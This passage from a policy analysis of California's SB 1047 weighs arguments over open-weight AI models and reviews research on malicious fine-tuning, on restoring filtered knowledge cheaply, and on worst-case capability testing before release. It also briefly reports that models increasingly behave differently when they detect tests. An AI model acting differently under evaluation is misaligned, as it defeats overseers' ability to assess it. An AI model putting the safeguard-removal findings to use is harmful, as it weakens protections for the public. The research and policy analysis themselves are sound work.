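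Some of the academics had business interests too. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's new AI company, which she did not disclose when she attacked the bill in *Fortune*, according to Lovely. Her Stanford institute receives money from Google and IBM. Li's tie matters most because Pelosi cited her as an authority. Stoica, the petition's first signer, co-founded the AI company Databricks, and LeCun signed as a professor at New York University although he also worked for Meta. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and Li and LeCun had professional reasons to value open research regardless of who invested in their work.

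The bill's supporters had interests of their own. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, got funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. That movement gives great weight to the risk of AI destroying humanity, and Tan used the connection to dismiss the bill's backers. The center's head, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Musk's company xAI. That tie is hard to interpret, because a rule on large models might have burdened xAI's rivals, but xAI's own Grok-3 could have faced the same duties. One signer of the veto petition alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, without naming any.

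After the veto, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). But his firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, stayed in the debate. They gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that backs the AI industry and had more than $51 million on hand by April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*).

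### Which amendments came from the campaign?

Wiener acknowledged that the campaign had influenced the June changes. At Y Combinator in July he thanked open-source developers for criticism that had led to amendments, and he named several in his July 1 letter. The evidence that the campaign influenced the August changes is less direct, because Anthropic and others were asking for changes at the same time.

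| Amendment | Evidence of a link to the campaign | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million cost condition, June | Wiener wrote that he added it to keep startups out | Strong |
| Limits on shutdown and on responsibility for fine-tuned copies, June | Wiener promised both in answer to open-source critics | Strong |
| Board seat for the open-source community, June | Wiener listed it among his changes for open source | Strong |
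| $10 million condition for fine-tuning, August | a16z had complained on August 2 that there was none; a sponsor called the new figure a protection for open source | Good |
| "Controlled by a developer" added to the shutdown definition, August | a16z had pointed out the gap on August 2 | Fair, from timing alone |
| End of the Frontier Model Division, August | Startups had attacked it since spring, but Anthropic also asked for its removal | Shared credit |
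| Reasonable care in place of reasonable assurance, August | Mozilla and a16z had both called the old term unclear | Fair |

Mozilla's group got part of what it wanted. The Legislature replaced the standard the group had found unclear and gave the open-source community a voice in changing the thresholds. But it deleted the definition of open-source AI that the group had hoped to broaden, and it kept the duty to test for harm from derivatives.

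The groups behind the August 27 letter accepted that Wiener's side had amended the bill in good faith. They still asked for a veto because the bill regulated the development of models rather than their misuse, an objection Wiener could not have met without giving up the bill. Chamber of Progress had made much the same objection in March, and Midha in June.

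## How strong was the case that the bill would harm open source?

The critics were right that even the final bill could have discouraged a company such as Meta from publishing the weights of a covered model. They were also right that the introduced text could have burdened small developers directly, but the enrolled text largely removed that problem. LeCun said the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. This greatly overstated the effect of the July text he was attacking, because no published model was large enough to be covered.

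The table shows how well each of the main objections held against the two texts.

| Objection | Introduced text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would stop publishing weights | Held | Held in part, for covered models only |
| The law should govern uses, not models | Weak for catastrophic misuse | Weak for catastrophic misuse |
| Vague duties favour firms with many lawyers | Held | Mostly failed, though some duties were still vague |
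| Startups and universities would lose the models they build on | Held | Held only if companies like Meta kept large models private |
| The thresholds would soon catch small developers | Held | Failed |
| China would take the lead in open models | Plausible | Plausible only for the largest models |
| Open release itself aids safety and spreads power | A real cost if companies stopped publishing | The same, for fewer models |

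### What the supporters claimed

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote on May 20 that almost all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements". He said duties would fall only on whoever trained the original model, and only if it was more powerful than any model then in existence. A developer that tested such a model and found no extremely hazardous capability would be "in the clear". Wiener wanted to protect open release "in the vast majority of cases", which allowed for exceptions when a model was too dangerous to publish.

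His claim about "no requirements" was questionable in May, because the performance clause could have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. By August it was accurate, because people who fine-tuned a covered model but stayed below the thresholds, or who built a product on one, had none of a developer's duties.

Hinton and Bengio wrote to the state's leaders on August 7 with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they argued that only the largest startups could afford training costs above $100 million. They did not discuss open weights in the letter, but Bengio and Lessig did elsewhere.

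Bengio (2024), writing in *Fortune*, said he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in all circumstances. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could undo the release. He thought society should act before much more capable models were published. He wanted society to decide democratically how much risk to accept, instead of leaving the decision to whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident".

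Lessig founded Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of openness. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared publishing the weights of a dangerous model to giving away a bomb that may be impossible to defuse. He accepted that current models probably posed no significant risk, and that poorer countries might get access to AI only through open projects. But he thought the risk of misuse would eventually be "clearly too great", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024).

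The supporters' best argument was irreversibility. A company cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so testing before release matters more for that company than for one that hosts its models, even if the chance of a catastrophe is small.

Bengio's example supports the general point better than it supports the bill. Abuse images are a grave harm, but they were not a "critical harm" under the bill, and the image models people used to make them were far below its compute threshold. Opponents also had a fair point when they wrote, in the R Street Institute's August coalition letter, that nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. Bengio and his co-signers replied that companies should not object to being held accountable for risks they considered science fiction. But tests and audits cost money even if the risk turns out not to exist.

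### Would developers have stopped publishing weights?

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, from late July, made this case better than most of the campaign did. The article, which drew on a week of conversations with both sides, acknowledged that many complaints concerned wording Wiener had already removed. It still agreed with the critics on "a fundamental point". Because the bill made Meta responsible for copies of its models that others had retrained not to refuse requests, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to publish any model above the threshold.

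He compared a large model to a truck, which somebody can fill with fertilizer and fuel to make a bomb. He said it would be absurd to make truck companies certify that nobody will do this. A model that helps criminals break into computers may help many more people secure them. He was unsure whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to such benefits.

The objection was very strong against the bill as introduced, because the positive safety determination had to allow for later modifications. Policy analyst Dean Ball concluded in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (Hyperdimensional) that the bill would "effectively outlaw" new open-source models. He imagined a hacker asking a model to write an email in which a water plant's IT director tells staff to reset their passwords. The request looks innocent, so no developer could rule it out.

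Ball's example was weaker than his general point. Under the bill, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, and people can write a convincing email without one. But the developer of a model skilled in virology or hacking could hardly have ruled out that strangers might elicit a hazardous capability from it. Ball's claim about all new open models was still too broad, because the bill would not have affected small models that performed well below the leading ones.

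The enrolled text gave developers more leeway by requiring reasonable care. Mowshowitz argued in his guide to the bill that this standard weighs costs against benefits, which is how American courts usually treat negligence. If a published model had helped companies fix security flaws that would have cost them $5 billion, and one gang had used it in an attack that cost $600 million, a court could have found the release reasonable. But none of the four considerations the bill listed for judging care mentioned a model's benefits, so Meta's lawyers could not have counted on that ruling.

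Meta also gained less from a release than other people did. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected Meta to benefit when outsiders improved its tools, as they had with its earlier open-source software. But the companies that fixed their security flaws would have paid Meta nothing, while the state could have sued Meta over the attack. A company in that position may keep a model private even if publishing it would do more good than harm. Lofgren cited a case in which Meta did hold models back over legal uncertainty. Meta refused to release its newest multimodal models in Europe, where it found the rules unpredictable, although it still let Europeans download the text-only 405B model.

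Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some releases and told Understanding AI that this would be "a sign that they should have been stopped". That is right for a model whose developer cannot reduce a serious risk with reasonable care, but less convincing for a safe model whose developer fears a lawsuit. The number of safe models the bill would have kept private depends on how well developers can distinguish them from dangerous ones before release.

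Some opponents greatly overstated the liability the bill would have created. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as saying that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". Under the enrolled text, a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable for retraining by others, and heavy fine-tuning would have shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner.

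The word "indefinite" did fit one part of the bill. Developers would have had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement every year as long as a model remained in public use or available to the public. A company could retire a hosted model and stop filing, but if it had published the weights, other people might keep the model available for decades. On the most natural reading, the company would have had to keep filing for as long as they did.

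### Should the law have governed uses instead?

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) wrote that the bill made a "fundamental mistake" by regulating AI technology instead of its applications. Mozilla's letter compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research company Answer.AI and helped develop the training method behind today's language models, made the argument in more detail in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). He distinguished between release, which means giving other people the weights and code, and deployment, which means running a system that uses them. Weights are a list of numbers and do nothing until somebody runs them. A deployed system has inputs, outputs and users, so its operator can test it, filter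 it and put a person in charge of its decisions. Howard therefore wanted the state to regulate deployment but not release.

This is a good rule for many harms. He mentioned Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a simple algorithm wrongly cut people off from social services. The government ran that system and could have tested it, and a limit on training compute would not have helped. Li similarly complained that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes, but the Legislature could still have passed other laws on those subjects under the bill.

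The rule works badly for the harms the bill did address. If a terrorist group uses a downloaded model to design a pathogen, the group is the deployer, and the company that published the weights was the last party likely to obey a safety rule. Howard conceded that another developer could always remove a system's safeguards, and that a law could only define what was illegal.

He also wrote that rules on release would not hurt companies that keep their weights private, but SB 1047 applied before a developer used a covered model for anything beyond training and evaluation. OpenAI would have had to assess a covered model before offering it through ChatGPT.

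Howard later added that information from the Assembly privacy committee had convinced him the definitions were originally meant to cover systems. But the August wording still regulated models. Its pre-release duties, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), apply to making "a covered model or covered model derivative" available.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, raised a more practical problem in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. A service such as ChatGPT combines several models, so a company could stay under a threshold by changing what it counted as "a model". Training five models with 5 × 10^25 operations each would take 2.5 × 10^26 in total, yet the bill would have covered none of them. Howard wanted the law to count the whole system. That would have closed the gap for hosted services, but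 published weights would still have needed a separate rule.

### Vague duties and legal costs

Ng worried that a developer could take precautions it honestly believed were reasonable, and that years later, after opinions about AI had changed, a prosecutor could persuade a jury that they were inadequate. Ng expected some teams to hire expensive lawyers and others to stop releasing advanced products. a16z said that big companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while startups would have to pay outside firms.

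The bill as introduced deserved much of this criticism. It required developers to follow guidance from federal and state bodies, standards organisations, and experts in universities and nonprofits. Ball asked what a developer should do if those sources contradicted each other. Small companies could also have faced these costs, because the performance clause could have covered their models.

By the time the bill reached Newsom, developers only had to consider such guidance. The perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division were gone, and "reasonable care" was a standard courts had applied for more than a century. The risk in Ng's story about the jury exists under negligence law in general, so developers faced it with or without SB 1047. The bill still did not specify which safeguards were "appropriate" for a model that strangers could modify, and no court had decided the question.

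The cost would not have ruined a company able to train a covered model. Mowshowitz ran an online prediction market on the price of the annual audit, and its traders gave an 81 percent chance that a developer could find one for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold. The market had few traders, so the figure is a rough guide, and a developer would have had other legal costs. A group of charities might have struggled more than a company, because the audits would have continued after its training grant ran out.

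a16z also predicted that lawyers would advise developers to list every imaginable danger in their annual statements, which would make the statements less informative. Removing the perjury clause weakened that incentive but did not eliminate it.

The vagueness favoured closed models more than it favoured large companies. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that a duty of "reasonable care" like SB 1047's disproportionately burdens developers who cannot see or control how others use their models. Meta had plenty of lawyers, but it had no way to monitor downloaded copies of its models.

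### What startups and universities stood to lose

In an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Li (2024) said the bill would hurt universities and "little tech" most, and called it a "death knell" for academic AI. She argued that "budding coders" cannot predict every use of their models, and that people would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered her point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He noted that the bill asked developers to guard against specific catastrophes, which is much less than predicting every use, and that a company able to spend $100 million on a training run is not "little tech". He also disputed her reading of the shutdown duty. Her reading had some basis in the July wording but none in the enrolled text.

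The enrolled bill placed no direct burden on a student who studied a downloaded model or a startup that adapted one cheaply. Li said that universities might come under the bill if they received enough money to train very large models. That could have happened to a private university such as Stanford, but the University of California was probably exempt, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and limited that word to individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

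Startups and researchers could still have suffered if companies had stopped giving them free models. A startup that builds a coding assistant on a free model pays only for the computers that run it. Without that model, it would have to use a weaker one or pay a company such as OpenAI for every request. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Y Combinator event in July that open-weight models let more small companies bring their ideas to market. Understanding AI warned that the market could end up with strong private models and much weaker free ones.

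Mowshowitz accepted that this could happen but thought it would matter little to universities, since most academics cannot afford to run the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte chips then common in AI work can hold. But researchers can benefit from a large model without running it. Howard mentioned Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia published so that others could generate training data with it. If such models became private, people who train small models would lose a source of data.

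The loss to startups would also have been limited to what a larger free model could have added, because they would still have had the models Meta had already published and any later ones below the threshold.

### Would the thresholds soon have caught small developers?

The case was strong against the bill as introduced, because of its performance clause. Ball explained that open-source developers compete on efficiency, and that new open models regularly matched GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its weights.

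a16z pressed the point against the July text, which had replaced that clause with the $100 million condition. It cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. It also recalled the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" by their speed and would today apply to a smartphone. Mozilla likewise expected startups and universities to pass the threshold soon. The firm objected as well that a state office could change the definition of a covered model from 2027, a power the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed in June.

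The cost condition answers most of this. Suppose a startup trained a model with 10^24 operations in 2024 and then increased its training by 4.1 times a year. It would reach 10^26 operations after:

log(100) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 3.3 years

At the prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million in 2024. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost when the startup gets there is:

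$174 million × 0.5^(3.3 ÷ 2) ≈ $55 million

The startup's training cost is well below $100 million, so the bill would not have covered its model. The old export rules had no cost threshold, which is why they would now apply to a phone. The state could have changed the bill's threshold for computing operations, but not the $100 million threshold.

The June coalition letter published by the R Street Institute raised the opposite problem. If computing kept getting cheaper, the letter argued, a company could train a similar model six months after its rival and escape the rules that bound the rival. This criticism was still valid for the enrolled text.

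### Would China have taken the lead?

Howard wrote in June 2024 that China was arguably already ahead in open models. He judged Alibaba's Qwen 2 and DeepSeek's coding model generally stronger than Llama 3 70B, then Meta's best published model. He argued that if California discouraged Meta from publishing, Americans who wanted full access to a model would have to rely on Chinese ones. Lambert agreed that anything that slowed open development in the United States would "heavily favor China", because people will use whatever open model is available. He worried less about the most advanced systems than about who supplies the many small models inside everyday products.

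A Chinese model can reproduce the Chinese government's censorship. Howard described how Qwen 2's answers denied that China had detention camps for Uyghurs. After an independent developer fine-tuned the model for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, its answers described the camps in detail. The example shows that people can correct a Chinese model with little additional training if they know what to look for. It would be harder to find a bias that nobody had thought to test for.

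Bengio and his co-signers replied that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. The comparison with China is loose, because the Chinese rules Howard described were partly meant to keep a model's answers politically acceptable. SB 1047 would also have been hard to enforce against a laboratory in Hangzhou with no office or assets in California, even if Californians downloaded its models. American companies would have followed the bill while some foreign competitors ignored it.

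The enrolled text still left American companies plenty of room to compete. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that worked through problems step by step, in January 2025, and its success alarmed American politicians and investors. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, whose technical report gives 37 billion weights in use for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

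6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3 percent of the bill's threshold. An American company could have trained and published a similar model with no duties under the enrolled text. The performance clause in the introduced text might have covered such a model, so the warning about China was much stronger in February than in August.

### Openness as a safeguard

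Many opponents thought open release made AI safer. Mozilla said researchers, civil society groups and regulators can test an open model more easily than a closed one. Howard argued that fully understanding a model's behaviour requires studying its weights, and compared AI with the open-source software that secures much of the internet.

Lessig rejected the comparison with software as "obviously fallacious", and said nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. His analogy is extreme, since no published model was anything like a nuclear weapon. But there is an important difference between open-source software and open weights in how well flaws can be repaired. The owners of a web server install its developers' repairs to protect themselves, but the people most interested in a model's ability to help make a weapon will keep the old copy.

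Researchers can also study a model's weights without the weights being public. Howard pointed out that safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind insist on access to the weights, but those teams work on models their employers keep private. A company or the government could give outside researchers access too. Lambert wanted something like this but did not trust the companies to choose the researchers, and a researcher who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to criticize it. Publishing the weights avoids both problems because anyone can then examine the model without asking.

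The argument about power is harder to answer. Zuckerberg wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes openness as a question of who controls AI, who benefits from it and who is responsible when it fails. Publishing weights gives other people many of the benefits and control over their copies. SB 1047 would have left much of the responsibility with the company that trained the model, which would have given it a reason to keep control as well.

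People who download Llama can use it as long as they like, but only Meta can decide whether to publish the next version. An open ecosystem that depends on one company can lose its source of new models if that company changes its strategy, even if no law restricts releases.

### What happened without the bill

Meta did become more cautious after the veto. In April 2025 it published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Both were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on their release. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not publish it. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released its new leading model, Muse Spark, without the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

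By December 2026, Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models, though their strongest were some months behind the best private models. American companies still released open models. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented them as American-made open AI that the whole world could build on.

So two things the opponents had predicted happened despite the veto. This weakens any claim that the veto was enough to keep Meta's models open or the United States ahead. It does not show that the bill would have been harmless, because nobody can know what Meta would have done under it. Meta had commercial reasons to change course, since it was spending far more on AI and its rivals could use whatever it published. With SB 1047 in force, Meta might have closed its best models a year earlier, kept its open models just below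 the threshold, or tested a larger one and published it with more confidence.

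## Can a developer foresee and limit what others do with released weights?

Before release, a developer can learn a good deal about what skilled outsiders could do with its model, but it has no reliable way to stop them. People who hold a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found this for all 21 open-weight models it tested, including five with special defences.

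De Gregorio calls a duty to prevent modification "technically infeasible" once the weights are public. But SB 1047 required developers only to take reasonable care before release. Much of the best evidence on how much such care could achieve dates from after the veto.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed that evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones, and that nobody yet knows how well technical protections against misuse work in the real world. Testing before release has also become harder, because models more often behave differently when they detect a test. They still thought developers should evaluate the risks, including malicious fine-tuning, before publishing weights.

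### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers add most safeguards late in training, after the model has learned the dangerous material. They can instead filter that material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data limits what a model knows about them. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on everything and the others on filtered data, using a keyword search and, in one version, a second program that checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, scoring no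 better than chance on one set of questions, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training (a step is one update of the weights). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of it. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the rival defence in the same study. This matters for the derivative rule because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm, and a developer that filters its data has some reason to expect that those users' copies will still lack the knowledge.

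Filtering failed when the researchers supplied a passage containing the missing information, because the filtered models could use it. No defence in the study worked when the researchers both supplied such passages and trained the models further.

Running 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle either. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues put the cost of undoing the filter at less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly the point where a model recovers the lost knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount their models withstood. Computing is cheap in either case, but suitable text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that the research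 datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, though these contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The models came in five sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but left it about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. The fine-tuning took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold. Data was no obstacle either, since most of the relevant sequences are public. The study measured general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause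 harm.

Both kinds of model were tiny by the bill's standards. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly 60 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, was too small for the bill to cover. The evidence on larger models is mixed. Recovery became harder as the protein models grew, and Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), also found that filtering worked better in larger language models. But they warned that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses, and they called for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

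Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can filter out a specialised area of virology and lose little else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer networks is to defending them. For the cyberattacks on the bill's list of critical harms, a developer would have had to rely more on testing.

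### Training a model towards its worst case

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version that someone else might build from it. Its researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's private models.

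OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two were about equal. The version retrained for hacking barely improved. In simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 completed any exercise without hints, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

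SB 1047 would have required a similar exercise, since a developer's protocol had to include tests of the risk from derivative models. The gpt-oss study answers the objection that nobody can assess a stranger's modifications in advance, because a developer does not need to predict each modification if it can estimate how far the most capable attacker would get. But OpenAI had its own training systems, specialist data and a large budget. A group of universities that had paid for a covered model would have struggled to test it as thoroughly.

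Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not add back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also acknowledged that most of their tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Their result describes what OpenAI could do in August 2025, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better training methods and better software to connect to the model. Through the bill's annual reassessment, a developer might have found that a published model had become more dangerous, but it could not have recalled the model.

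The study also suggests that light filtering of training data achieves little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed-weight model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made this cut.

### Marginal risk and what a model "materially enabled"

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would make much difference, given the open models people could already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests another open model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss had a small marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. They had not trained the rival models to be as dangerous as possible, so the comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss added.

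After a disaster, the bill's phrase "materially enabled" would have raised much the same question, so a developer that had already run a comparison like OpenAI's would have had useful evidence for its defence.

However, the two tests have different baselines. Suppose two companies publish covered models that contain the same dangerous information. By the marginal-risk test, the second release adds almost no risk. Under the bill, neither company could have cited the other's model to show that the information was available elsewhere, because the bill did not count other covered models as sources.

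That rule looks harsh on the second company, but there is a good reason for it. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each new model makes an attack 5 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet after fifteen releases:

1.05^15 ≈ 2.08

The chance of success has doubled, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues also cautioned against looking at marginal risk alone. For harms that come from information, the bill would have stopped a developer of a covered model from making this small-contribution argument by pointing to another developer's covered model.

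### What $294,000 added to DeepSeek-V3

The bill's fine-tuning thresholds were based on the assumption that a model given a modest amount of further training is still essentially the original developer's. DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of that assumption because DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

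In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that this further training cost $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. Training V3 had taken about 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million, so the further training cost about 5 percent as much. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 solved 39 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, and R1 solved 80 percent.

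V3's pre-training gives a rough idea of how many operations R1 took:

Operations per chip-hour: 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 2.66 million ≈ 1.24 × 10^18

Operations for R1: 147,000 × 1.24 × 10^18 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23

| | Turning V3 into R1 | What a fine-tuner needed to become a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | About 1.8 × 10^23 | At least 3 × 10^25 |
| Computing cost | $294,000 | More than $10 million |

V3 was too small for the bill to cover, but a larger model might have followed similar proportions. If the same kind of training took 5.3 percent of the computing behind the smallest covered model, it would need 5.3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $9.2 million at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Both figures are below the bill's thresholds, so a stranger could have transformed the model's reasoning while the original developer remained responsible for the model.

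The assumption was therefore partly right. Most of the computing went into V3, which also supplied most of R1's knowledge, and this is a reason to keep some responsibility with V3's developer. But R1 could do things that V3 could not, and tests of V3 as published would have revealed little about those abilities. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and failed experiments, and DeepSeek knew its own model well. An outsider would have had to spend more to produce the same abilities first, and less once DeepSeek had described its method.

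Whether a careful developer would have foreseen R1 depends on when it released its weights. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason in a broadly similar way, in September 2024. Anyone publishing a large model that December, as DeepSeek did with V3, had reason to ask how such training would change it. A developer publishing two years earlier could hardly have foreseen the gain in capability, so under a standard of reasonable care it would probably not have been liable, even though its weights had made the gain possible.

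A developer can reduce the problem by using the strongest known training methods itself before testing the model. Others then have less to gain from those methods, though someone may still invent a better one after the release. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, which helps explain why more of it added so little to the model's hacking ability.

### A proposed framework for release decisions

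In November 2026 two organisations proposed a way to turn this evidence into decisions. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. Because the developer cannot control access afterwards, they would also treat the model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Developers would test for the worst case, compare the model with existing tools, and then place it in one of three zones:

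- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified copies, and the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release, access for approved researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line set in advance for a particular danger, and the developer suspends the release.

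Z.AI says it released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, wider hosted access followed, and the weights came last.

The red zone resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The yellow zone sets out choices that the bill allowed but did not describe, which would have helped a company unsure whether to publish. A staged release gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. De Gregorio suggested a legal safe harbour, which SB 1047 lacked, for developers that follow good practice in testing and release.

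The framework is voluntary, however, and leaves much to judgement. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the danger level should be for open weights, and developers would mostly classify their own models. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures that other parties would take, such as the websites that host copies.

They also leave open who should be responsible for a harmful modification, which Bengio and colleagues also call unclear. SB 1047 at least assigned responsibility, even if its thresholds were crude. Tse and colleagues describe the European approach, under which someone who modifies a model takes over a provider's duties if the change significantly alters its abilities, generality or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a third of the original training compute as their main sign of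 a significant change. R1's 5 percent would have fallen well short of that, although the European approach sounds better suited to such a case than SB 1047's.

### The case that restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the debate focuses on the wrong point of control. If rich countries restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to oversee. Poorer countries would lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so a downloaded model is often the most practical way to run AI under local control.

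Gomes argues that restrictions push activity out of sight. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled AI chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules when they badly want something that already exists, but they are weaker evidence about a model whose developer never publishes the weights. If no other available model is as capable, an attacker cannot get the same thing elsewhere, at least until a competitor catches up, though R1 showed that this can happen quickly.

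Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards on closed models when the company lets customers train them. That is true, but the company can inspect the training data and keeps control of the resulting model. His stronger criticism is that rules based on compute thresholds will miss the most dangerous modifications, which need very little computing. The $80 experiment on protein models supports this criticism, which also applies to the bill's rule for fine-tuners, though not to its duties on the original developer.

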